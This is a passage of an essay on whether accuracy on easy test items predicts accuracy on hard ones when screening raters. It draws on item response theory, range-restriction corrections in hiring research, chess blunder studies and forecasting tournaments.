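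Hard items may also need knowledge that easy ones don't. Suppose accuracy on the hard items in the three-ability example depends entirely on knowledge of databases. This knowledge has the same three levels and accuracy curve as ability did before. It matches general ability for half the raters and is unrelated to it for the rest. The correlation between scores on twenty easy items and a hundred hard ones then falls from 0.44 to 0.22. Raters who get at least 19 easy items right average 65.8% on the hard ones, compared with 67.0% when one ability determined both scores and 64.5% for raters chosen without a test. A longer easy test would help only up to a point, because the correlation would be just 0.46 even if both scores were measured perfectly.

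### Items that mislead better raters

Test designers usually assume that more ability never makes a person worse at an item. Hattie attributes an explicit version of this assumption to Jane Loevinger, who wrote in the 1940s that the abilities needed for one item may help with another or make no difference, but will not hinder. An item with negative discrimination violates this assumption, because the chance of a correct answer falls as ability rises. In the IRT formula, such an item has a discrimination parameter, a, below zero.

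Accuracy on an item can also fall and then rise as knowledge increases. Suppose a question asks whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. People who have heard of neither city will guess, and half will be right. People who know a little may choose Sydney because it is more famous, while those who know more will choose Canberra. McDonald (1962), in *A General Approach to Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, tried to allow for relationships like this, but the usual IRT curve either rises throughout or falls throughout.

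In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) found that people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones on two-choice items that most people got right, but that the pattern reversed on items that most people got wrong. Koriat (2018) reported the same reversal across 16 experiments. So asking raters how sure they are won't reliably identify their mistakes on items that most people get wrong, and relying on their confidence may favor the wrong answers.

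Warning people about misleading items doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment from the 2017 paper, twenty students judged which pairs of lines and which pairs of shapes would lead most people to the wrong answer. They flagged 53% of the pairs that did mislead most people and 51% of those that didn't. Koriat found a similar failure with general-knowledge questions, except when participants learned the correct answers. However, people could identify problems that invited a quick intuitive mistake.

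Koriat argues that on many misleading items, people reach the wrong answer by the same process that usually gives them the right one. They rely on clues that are generally valid but happen to point the wrong way. We might therefore expect raters who use those clues better to sometimes make more mistakes, as stronger chess players do in certain positions. But these experiments compared confidence and accuracy across items and answers, so they don't show that people who do well on ordinary items do worse on misleading ones. An item can mislead most people and still have positive discrimination, meaning that better raters are more likely to get it right. If the low, middle and high ability groups got an item right 20%, 30% and 60% of the time, most raters would be wrong but the best would still be the most accurate.

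Now suppose the weakest raters are guessing and get an item right 50% of the time, the middle group gets it right 35% of the time, and the strongest are usually misled and get it right only 20% of the time. Without screening, 35% of answers are correct. Admitting only raters who got at least 19 easy items right lowers this to 31%. A majority vote of three randomly chosen applicants would be right only 28% of the time. Discussion may not help either. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that following the more confident of two people improved accuracy on items that most people got right but reduced it on items that most people got wrong. Pairs who discussed misleading items also did worse than individuals.

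Misleading items also make it riskier to use unanimous answers as gold. If 80% of workers choose the same wrong answer, three workers picked at random will all choose it 51% of the time, and workers who answer correctly will then be marked wrong. When strong raters fail a gold item more often than weak ones, the item may be misleading or the employer's answer may be wrong. The scores look the same either way, so someone has to check the answer independently.

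### Testing for a second skill

To check whether hard items need a second skill, a researcher can give the same raters a set of easy items and a set of hard ones, all with expert-verified answers. The researcher then correlates the two scores and corrects for attenuation, as in the earlier example. A corrected correlation below 1 is not enough to show a second skill, because a single ability gave only 0.92 in that example.

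A better comparison is with simulated raters who have only one ability. A note published with Bond's article recommends a baseline like this for factor analysis. The researcher fits a one-ability IRT model that allows for guessing to the real answers, then uses it to simulate many sets of answers from the same number of raters to the same items. Repeating the analysis on each simulated set shows the range of results one ability could produce. This is more informative than judging by eye whether the first factor is large enough, a common practice that *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* criticises for lacking a firm quantitative basis.

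If the real correlation falls within the simulated range, curvature and luck are enough to explain it. If it is clearly lower, there may be a second skill, provided the model's assumptions about guessing and the shape of the curves are realistic. With only 50 raters, chance could easily hide even the difference between 0.92 and the database case's 0.46, but a few hundred would usually be enough to detect it.

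Misleading items can look like evidence of a second skill, and a graph can help find them. Carroll divided people into groups by total score and plotted each group's accuracy against item difficulty. It is better here to group people by their scores on half of the easy items and plot their accuracy on all the other items, so that the same lucky answers don't count twice. If one ability determines accuracy on all the items, the stronger groups should stay ahead at every difficulty, apart from chance, though the gaps may narrow. If the lines cross on the hard items, the researcher should look for misleading questions and wrong answer keys, then repeat the comparison without those items.

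The last step is to vary subject and difficulty separately. The researcher could write easy and hard questions about both databases and everyday topics. If easy database questions predict accuracy on hard database questions much better than everyday questions that are equally easy and reliable, then raters differ in their knowledge of the subject. In that case, the employer doesn't have to use only hard items to test that knowledge.

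## What happens to a test's predictive power once the pool has been screened?

An employer can usually compare test scores with later work only for raters who passed, which makes the test look less predictive than it was. This effect is called range restriction. In the three-ability example, scores on twenty easy items correlate at 0.44 with scores on a hundred hard ones across all applicants, but at only 0.22 among raters who got at least 19 easy items right.

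Every admitted rater scored 19 or 20 on the easy items, so the standard deviation of easy scores falls from 1.38 items among all applicants to 0.50 among those admitted. Scores on the hard items vary almost as much as before, with a standard deviation of 8.0 percentage points instead of 8.3. Raters who scored 20 still average higher on the hard items than raters who scored 19 (68.8% against 65.2%), but that gap accounts for little of the variation in hard scores. If the employer had required a perfect score, every admitted rater would have the same easy score, and no correlation could be calculated.

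The test was still useful. Admitted raters get 67.0% of hard items right on average, while the rejected applicants would have got 60.3%, a figure the employer never sees.

### Thorndike's correction

Psychologists have long used formulas to estimate the correlation in the whole pool from the one among the people admitted. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, a help page for statistical software, gives the standard formula for selection on the test itself, named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

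R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here r is the correlation among those admitted, R is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' test scores divided by the standard deviation of admitted applicants' scores. An employer who has kept the scores of rejected applicants can calculate U.

The formula extends the pattern among admitted raters to everyone else. If the standard deviation of their hard scores is s, a straight line fitted to their results explains a variance of r²s² and leaves (1 − r²)s² unexplained. If the same line holds for all applicants, whose easy scores are U times as spread out, it explains r²U²s² among them. If the scatter around the line is also the same, the unexplained variance is still (1 − r²)s². R is the square root of the explained share of the applicants' total variance, with the same sign as r.

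In the example, U is 1.38 / 0.50, or about 2.76, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.53. The true correlation among all applicants is only 0.44. The next table shows why the formula overestimates it.

| Easy items right, out of 20 | Expected accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|
| 16 | 57.7% |
| 17 | 59.5% |
| 18 | 62.0% |
| 19 | 65.2% |
| 20 | 68.8% |

The relationship is a curve that gets steeper towards the top. Most raters who score 16 or 17 come from the weakest group, so one more mistake lowers their expected score on the hard items only slightly. Going from 19 to 20 raises the expected score by 3.6 points, whereas the best straight line through all the applicants rises by 2.7 points per easy item. The formula uses data from only the steepest part of the curve and applies that slope to the rest.

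Even so, 0.53 is closer to 0.44 than the uncorrected 0.22 is. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, describe a similar result from real data. In 1994 Held and Foley used the enlistment test scores of 147,288 US Navy personnel to simulate selection ranging from admitting everyone to admitting one in ten. The corrected correlations were less accurate under the strictest selection, but they were always closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones. Carretta and Ree also cite research finding that corrections tend to be too small on average. An easy test with a high pass mark may be an exception, because scores bunch near the maximum.

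The correction also depends on who counts as the pool. In Carretta and Ree's example, a law school that wants to know how well an admissions test predicts its students' grades should calculate U from its own applicants. National test-takers are likely to vary more, so using their scores would make the correction too large. Similarly, an employer who recruits only engineers shouldn't use the spread of scores among crowd workers in general.

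### Selection on something related

Thorndike's formula is for direct selection, where the employer hires people based on the same scores it later studies. In indirect selection, the employer hires them based on something related to those scores, such as an interview or a degree. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, call indirect selection the most common kind of range restriction. In their simulations, a method designed for indirect selection was more accurate than the direct formula.

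Suppose the employer in the example hides twenty new easy items among the admitted raters' work. Scores on these items correlate at 0.39 with scores on the hard ones, compared with only 0.22 for the entrance test, which used the same kind of items. Some raters passed the entrance test by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the new items, so scores spread out again. An employer can therefore learn more about differences among its current raters from hidden checks than from their entrance scores.

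*Indirect Selection* gives a formula for how much selection on one measure, Z, narrows scores on another, X:

u_X = √(1 − ρ²(1 − u_Z²))

Each u is a measure's standard deviation among those admitted divided by its standard deviation among all applicants, so it is the inverse of U. The correlation between the two measures in the whole pool is ρ. If an employer admits the top half of applicants on a normally distributed interview score, the interview scores keep 60% of their spread. Scores on another test keep 92% of theirs if the test correlates at 0.5 with the interview, and 70% if it correlates at 0.9.

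This can mislead an employer who is choosing between an old test and a new one. In an invented case from Carretta and Ree, a company hires management trainees on a test of mental ability and later gives them a test of leadership. Among the trainees, mental ability correlates at 0.29 with job performance and leadership at 0.35, so the new test looks better. But the company's hiring has narrowed the range of mental ability scores much more than the range of leadership scores. After the appropriate corrections, the correlations are 0.46 for mental ability and 0.40 for leadership.

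Real admissions often combine both kinds of selection. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* studied medical schools that selected students on both school grades and an admission test, so it corrected for the two together, using data on all the applicants.

### How admission can create a negative correlation

Selection can also make two unrelated strengths look opposed. Suppose half of all applicants pass a test of easy items and half know databases well, with no correlation between the two. The employer admits anyone with at least one of these strengths. Out of 100 applicants, 25 have both, 25 only pass the test, 25 only know databases, and the employer rejects the 25 who have neither.

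Among the 75 admitted raters, everyone who failed the easy test knows databases, but only half of those who passed do. The correlation between the two strengths was zero among all applicants and is −0.5 among those admitted. Suppose raters who know databases get 75% of the hard database items right and the others get 55%. Admitted raters who passed the test then average 65%, and those who failed it average 75%. In the full pool, those who passed and those who failed would both have averaged 65%. An employer who saw only the admitted raters might wrongly conclude that skill on easy items makes people worse at hard ones.

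The same thing can happen even when the two strengths are positively correlated among applicants. If 30 applicants have both, 30 have neither and 20 have each one alone, the correlation is 0.2 among all applicants and −0.4 among those admitted, who have at least one. Thorndike's formula can't correct this, because the corrected correlation always has the same sign as the observed one. Formulas that account for everything the employer selected on can sometimes correct it.

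The US Army Air Forces came across such a reversal during the Second World War, when they let 1,036 men begin pilot training whatever their aptitude scores. Carretta and Ree report that every test predicted success in training when Thorndike analysed the whole group. When he included only the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some correlations were no longer statistically significant, and one was negative. A researcher with data only on qualified men might have thrown out a useful test, or even preferred people who did badly on it.

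### A dispute over hiring tests

Few employers have data like that, so most estimates of how well hiring tests work depend on corrections. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of research on predicting job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that many of its figures were too high because of excessive corrections for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set out the old and new estimates, including these:

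| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but much of the argument is about which studies to correct. Reviewers who pool many studies rarely know how strict the selection was in each one, so they have usually averaged the restriction in the few studies that reported it and applied that average to all of them. In most of the studies that reported it, employers had tested applicants and used the scores to hire, which narrows the range of scores a lot. But in about 80% of the studies in these reviews, the people tested already had the job, and their employers had chosen them in other ways. Selection in those studies was indirect, and Sackett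 and colleagues argue that it usually had little effect on the range of scores.

The size of the correction matters a great deal for cognitive tests. In Hunter's analysis of data from the US Employment Service, the basis of the 1998 estimate, scores were spread about 50% more widely in the full pool than in the average study. With Thorndike's formula, that difference would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, applied a similar method to a newer set of studies using the same tests and found a difference of only 6%, which would raise 0.25 to 0.26. From other researchers' reanalysis of the older studies, they derived a difference of about 16%, which would raise 0.25 to 0.29.

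In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that range restriction can be substantial even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be, for example if the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants using a method that correlates above 0.7 with the test, but they think few of the studies were like that. They say they favour correcting for it whenever a study provides the necessary information.

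Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a 1980 analysis in which the average uncorrected correlation was 0.23 in studies that tested people before measuring performance and 0.21 in studies of existing employees. They take this as a sign that range restriction was similar in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that the analysis didn't separate studies in which employers had hired on the test from those in which they hadn't. A 1984 review did, and found average correlations for cognitive tests of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 when researchers tested people in advance but nobody used the scores to hire, and 0.26 when employers did use them. This supports Sackett and colleagues, although the groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

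Cucina and Hayes make the stronger point that the revised estimates measure how well tests predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance. In one set of studies they summarise, reasoning tests had uncorrected correlations of 0.11 to 0.20 with supervisors' ratings but 0.32 to 0.47 with performance on simulated work tasks. Accuracy on hard items is more like performance on a simulated task than a supervisor's opinion, so the estimate of 0.31 is a poor guide to how well a cognitive test would predict a rater's accuracy.

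More recent data have lowered the estimates further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett also worked on, put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.22 in studies from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that correcting for range restriction now makes little difference in about three-quarters of cases. They attribute this change to employers increasingly requiring degrees, which makes applicants for a given job similar in ability before anyone tests them. If so, a test can lose predictive power among applicants even if its questions stay the same, because the applicants have already been partly screened.

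The debate continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the critics, supports the tests' continued use in hiring and admissions. Sackett's central objection seems sound, since the strictness of selection in one study is a poor guide to its strictness in another where employers hired differently. It is harder to establish how much selection had narrowed the range of scores in the older studies.

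### Reading a weak correlation

An entrance test can be useful even if its scores barely predict accuracy among current raters. In the three-ability example, an employer who dropped the test because of the 0.22 correlation would lose the 2.5 points of accuracy that screening adds on hard items. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* warns of a similar error in studies of college students. Students vary less in intelligence than the general population, so intelligence can look less important to their later success than it is.

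It is just as wrong to assume that a weak correlation must have been strong before screening. Thorndike's formula corrects a correlation of 0 to 0, however strict the selection. A test that never measured anything relevant will also fail to distinguish accurate from inaccurate raters among those who passed it, and its defenders can blame range restriction.

With few raters, an employer can't tell from the data which mistake it is making. Suppose the correlation among 50 admitted raters is 0. Allowing for chance, the long-run correlation among raters admitted in this way could plausibly lie between about −0.28 and 0.28. With the example's U of 2.76, Thorndike's formula widens that range to about −0.6 to 0.6 for all applicants, so the test could have been very useful, useless or harmful.

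Even a weak positive correlation is hard to interpret. In the earlier case, hard items depended on knowledge of databases, which only partly matched general ability, and the correlation was 0.22 among all applicants. Among those who scored at least 19, it would be 0.11. If a single ability governed everything, the correlation in that same high-scoring group would be 0.22. To have a good chance of telling 0.11 from 0.22, the employer would need more than 500 admitted raters, each with a hundred hard items checked against known answers. It could learn more from far fewer people if some of them had failed the test and done the hard work anyway, as the wartime trainees did.

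## Does chess skill on easy positions carry over to hard ones?

Weak chess players often attempt hard positions without having to pass a test first, so researchers can see how they do. An employer, by contrast, never sees the work of applicants it turned away. Better players are generally more accurate on both easy and hard positions, with a few odd exceptions. But everyone is less accurate on hard positions, and the drop is sometimes larger than the difference in accuracy between an amateur and a grandmaster.

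Chess suits the question for other reasons too. Researchers can check moves with engines, which play far better than any human. In positions with few pieces, they can look up the right answer. Players get constant feedback because they lose pieces and games when they make mistakes. Their ability ranges from beginner to world champion, which makes a relationship between two scores easier to detect.

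### Players and puzzles on one scale

An Elo rating summarises a player's past results in one number. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal players expect 0.5, and a player rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91. This is the IRT curve without guessing, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. If discrimination is 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 rating points.

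Puzzle websites use the same idea to rate puzzles. Lichess treats a puzzle as an opponent that wins whenever someone fails to solve it, as *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains. Each attempt counts as a rated game, according to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), which used 4.4 million of the site's puzzles. Lichess's system, Glicko-2, also tracks how uncertain each rating is, but Elo's formula gives a rough estimate of how often a player will solve a puzzle. By that formula, someone rated 1500 should solve about 76% of puzzles rated 1300 and 9% of those rated 1900. We can predict that drop only because other people have already tried the harder puzzles and Lichess has the solutions.

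Rating all players on one scale doesn't prove that a single skill explains their performance. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced a program that imitates players of different strengths, found the single scale robust in practice but acknowledged that better models might reveal differences among players with equal ratings. Chess.com gives players one rating for games and another for puzzles. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave both ratings to the eight strong players who judged whether puzzles suited particular users.

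A puzzle's rating also depends on who has tried it. Under Elo's formula, adding 200 points to a puzzle's rating should multiply a solver's odds of success by 0.32. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization*, the same increase multiplied the language models' odds by 0.45 on puzzles of three to five moves and by 0.72 on shorter ones. Puzzles that were much harder for people were therefore only somewhat harder for the models.

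### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with six pieces or fewer. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, and a file called a tablebase lists each position's result under perfect play. The researchers could therefore define a blunder exactly, as a move that gives up a certain win or a certain draw. Engine scores are less exact because they are estimates, and two moves with different scores may lead to the same result. The data covered 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments, excluding lost positions, where no blunder is possible.

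Their main measure of difficulty, the blunder potential β, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. It is also how often someone moving at random would blunder. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, their blunder rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This formula roughly fits the data when c is 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. It gives these rates of avoiding blunders:

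| Blunder potential | Online amateurs | Tournament players | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.2% | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 98.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 91.7% | 29.2 |

The formula is the IRT curve again, with ability ln c, difficulty ln(β/(1 − β)), discrimination 1 and no separate guessing rate. A single ability therefore describes the averages fairly well. The tournament players stay ahead at every level of danger, so the rank claim holds. But an amateur's 97% on the safest positions in the table would be a very poor forecast of their accuracy on the most dangerous ones. Choosing the tournament players improves accuracy a great deal on dangerous positions but only a little on safe ones. Some of the gap may be due to time limits, since many of the amateurs had only three minutes for a whole game.

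Among the amateurs alone, higher-rated players blundered less often, by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential. Suppose one player blunders half as often as another, 1% against 2% in safe positions and 20% against 40% in dangerous ones. Choosing the better player prevents one blunder in every hundred safe positions and twenty in every hundred dangerous ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an examiner would need about 2,300 safe positions from each player, but only about 80 dangerous ones. Hard items are much more useful here than in the earlier two-choice example, because lucky guesses are rare when most legal moves are blunders.

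Difficulty still mattered more than skill. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 raised amateurs' blunder rate by more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders in a set of amateur moves, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on measures of difficulty were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers analyzed 25 positions separately, each with more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy.

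The low figures for skill are for single moves. Small advantages add up over a game, and Elo's formula predicts that a player rated 1800 will score about 97% against one rated 1200. Similarly, a rater's test score could be a poor guide to whether any one label is correct but a useful guide to their average accuracy over hundreds of labels.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

Some endgame positions had occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could plot blunder rate against player rating for each one. In several of the most common positions, players of all ratings blundered about equally often. In several others, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. The researchers call this second group skill-anomalous, and in IRT terms these positions have negative discrimination.

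The stronger players don't seem to have been taking a calculated risk. In the examples shown, the player to move had a certain win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could gain them nothing.

The cause is unclear. Strong players know more standard methods, so they may be more likely to use one where it doesn't work. This would be an example of the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea stops someone from finding a better one. Sheridan and Reingold studied the effect in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, using problems in which the familiar move was either second-best or a blunder. Anderson and colleagues didn't test this explanation for their endgames. Another possible cause is that strong and weak players reached the positions with different amounts of time left.

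These positions came up in ordinary games, so such exceptions aren't limited to trick questions written by psychologists. They were detectable only because the tablebase gave the right answer independently of what strong players chose.

### Easy and hard problems under test conditions

Anderson and colleagues grouped players by their results in whole games, so their analysis doesn't show how well a player's accuracy on easy positions predicts their accuracy on hard ones. A fixed set of problems is better for that. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, gave a representative sample of active players the Amsterdam Chess Test, which includes choosing moves, predicting moves, recalling positions and answering questions about chess. They found that the test was very reliable and strongly predicted measures based on Elo ratings.

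*A Latent Space Accumulator Model for Response Time* (Jin, Yun and colleagues, 2022) describes 40 of the test's move-choosing problems, which rise in difficulty and allow 30 seconds each. Twenty are tactical, ten are endgames, and ten test longer-term positional judgment. A test with that mixture can predict ratings well even if its easy problems alone would not.

Van der Maas and Wagenmakers found that scores were more closely related to players' ratings when they included response times, particularly for easy items. Strong players who all solve an easy problem can still differ in how fast they solve it. Employers could time raters too, although a fast correct answer on a two-choice item may be a guess.

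The statistical software package LNIRT includes the answers and response times of 259 players in its *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data*. A researcher could use these to correlate scores on the easy and hard problems, then compare the result with the correlation for simulated players who have only one ability, as described earlier.

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud. Vidulich and Tsang summarise the results in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026). The stronger group (average rating 2194) chose better moves than the weaker group (average rating 1836). On easy positions, the stronger players kept the first move they mentioned 73% of the time and the weaker players 50%. On difficult positions, the stronger players kept it 22% of the time and the weaker players 25%. Both groups' final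 moves were better than their first ones, especially on difficult positions. Easy items may therefore mostly test how good someone's first idea is, while hard items also test how well they check and replace it.

The overall relationship with skill was weak, however. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill and the quality of the final move for 15.2% (correlations of about 0.28 and 0.39). They note that an earlier study found 29.2% for the final move, but that theirs used more positions and so measured performance more reliably.

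In that experiment, Chassy and colleagues showed 56 positions, for five seconds each, to 63 players rated from about 2000 to above 2800. The players then judged who was ahead on a seven-step scale, and the researchers compared their judgments with an engine's. Players' chess ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.66. World-class players were wrong by 1.17 steps on average and the weakest group by 1.58. The average error was 1.31 steps on simple positions and 1.50 on complex ones.

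Here the difference between the best and weakest groups was about twice the difference between simple and complex positions, whereas in Anderson's data difficulty mattered more than skill. The complex positions had only about nine more pieces than the simple ones, and the number of pieces is a crude measure of difficulty. Whether skill or difficulty matters more depends on how much each varies, so an employer can't assume that either one will.

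Accuracy also depends on the type of problem. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially when they had to choose quickly. A test with only strategic questions could miss much of their weakness.

### Does fast play reveal deeper skill?

The best-known evidence that quick judgments reflect deeper skill comes from blitz chess, in which each player has about five minutes per game. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared results in three sets of blitz tournaments with players' ratings. Although players had less than 5% of the normal time, their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings. Vidulich and Tsang give the range as 64% to 81%, or correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. Burns took this as evidence that players differ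 mainly in fast processes such as recognising familiar patterns.

These correlations don't show that accuracy on easy items predicts accuracy on hard ones. A blitz game contains hard positions as well as easy ones, and having only seconds to think makes all of them harder. Tournament results also combine hundreds of moves, so luck affects them less than it affects a score on twenty easy items.

Chang and Lane argue in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) that blitz players can still work out sequences of moves. Chassy and colleagues note that in Chang and Lane's data, strong players sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on one move. Blitz results therefore reflect both quick recognition and slower calculation, as well as skill at choosing which moves to spend time on.

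Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas found in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) that differences in rating predicted results less well when players had less time.

Researchers have also disagreed about how much worse strong players perform when they have to hurry. Gobet and Simon, in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov, a top grandmaster, performed only slightly worse when playing about six grandmasters at once. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, which critics cited by Vidulich and Tsang consider a substantial drop. By Elo's formula, a player rated 2750 would score about 65% against one rated 2646.

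Vidulich and Tsang compared games that 20 grandmasters played against the same opponents at normal and blitz speeds. The grandmasters lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move to mistakes in normal games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse in blitz. This is compatible with Burns's high correlations, because players can keep most of their ranking in fast play even if they all become less accurate.

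Vidulich and Tsang found that in world championship matches, moves made in under a minute were usually better than slower ones, presumably because players moved quickly when the choice was easy. But quick moves were worse when players had five minutes or less before a deadline. The players could often tell which moves needed thought, but they needed enough time to think them through.

A newer analysis, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), also gives time a larger role than Anderson's 53% might suggest. It trained a model to imitate human play, including errors under time pressure. On 183,426 positions from games where players were short of time, the model blundered about as often as people did. When the researchers gave it a comfortable amount of time on the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. This figure is the model's estimate of how often people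 would have blundered with more time, and it was not tested in an experiment on people. The result is consistent with Anderson's data, in which extra time made little difference unless players had less than about ten seconds left.

### What chess has that most rating work lacks

The inference from easy to hard is probably more reliable in chess than it usually is in rating work. The rules and the goal of chess stay the same at every level of difficulty, and competitive players have a reason to try on easy and hard positions alike. An employer can't assume that either condition holds for the rater with the database question.

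Chess players also tend to get more feedback than raters. A player who overlooks a threat often finds out within a few moves and can review the game with an engine afterwards. A rater who picks the worse of two database repairs may never find out, so long experience with hard items won't necessarily improve their judgment. Even in chess, feedback is incomplete, because a player who makes a mistake in a winning endgame may still win if the opponent makes one too.

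Chess samples also tend to cover a much wider range of ability than a pool of people already hired for similar skills. In Chassy's experiment, which found a correlation of 0.66, the average ratings of the weakest and strongest groups were about 600 points apart. If the players' ratings had been half as spread out and the relationship had otherwise stayed the same, Thorndike's formula implies a correlation of only about 0.41.

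## Does a forecasting record on checkable questions predict judgment on distant ones?

People who forecast well on questions that resolve within months tend to keep forecasting well on similar questions, and their record predicts this better than intelligence tests do. Far less evidence exists about questions set decades ahead. Researchers studying chess endgames could look up the right move however hard the position was, but forecasts of what will happen by 2100 can't be checked yet.

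Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored tournaments on geopolitical questions that took a few weeks to several months to resolve. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research groups, called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters.

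### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

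Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. If the event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says so averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

Luck also affects the score a lot. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% to each of 20 unrelated events, while another answers 50% every time. The better forecaster will still get the worse score about 11% of the time, and the two will tie another 11%. With 100 events, the better forecaster gets the worse score only about 1% of the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a Good Judgment Project participant's article in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, similarly estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

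### From one set of questions to the next

Each year the Good Judgment Project put its top performers into elite teams. If they had mostly been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. Working with other good forecasters may explain some of this, so the result doesn't show how much a person's record predicts by itself.

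Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, measured this more directly in a later IARPA competition. In 2018, 326 volunteers took tests of reasoning and political knowledge, answered questionnaires about how they think, and then each made at least five forecasts on a set of 188 geopolitical questions. Their test results and questionnaire answers, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. When the researchers added people's records on the first 80 questions to resolve, the combined data explained up to 57% of the variance in accuracy on the other 108. In 2019 they repeated the study with 547 paid online workers. Tests, questionnaires and demographics explained 11% of the variance, and adding records on 200 questions raised the figure to 53%.

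These percentages describe lasting differences between people and exclude luck on individual questions, so they don't mean that anyone could predict single forecasts this well. Records became more useful than traits once about 20 questions had resolved. But among the volunteers, the most useful part of a short record was the number of forecasts a person had made, possibly because people who often revise their forecasts tend to be more accurate. Estimated ability became more useful than that number after 40 questions.

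To estimate ability, the researchers had to account for which questions people chose to answer and when. A perfectly informed forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.05 on events with a 95% chance and 0.25 on coin tosses, so a plain average favors people who choose easy questions. It also favors people who answer late, because questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

Bo and colleagues had used IRT to adjust for the difficulty of the questions each person answered, but not for timing. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016) developed models for comparing people who forecast at different times. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu built on both. In their model, each question has its own discrimination and two levels of expected accuracy, one long before the deadline and one at the deadline. The 57% figure comes from this model. A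 simpler statistical adjustment for question and timing gave 41%, and an average that ignored timing gave 34%. In tests on fresh questions, however, the IRT model did not predict significantly better than the simpler adjustment.

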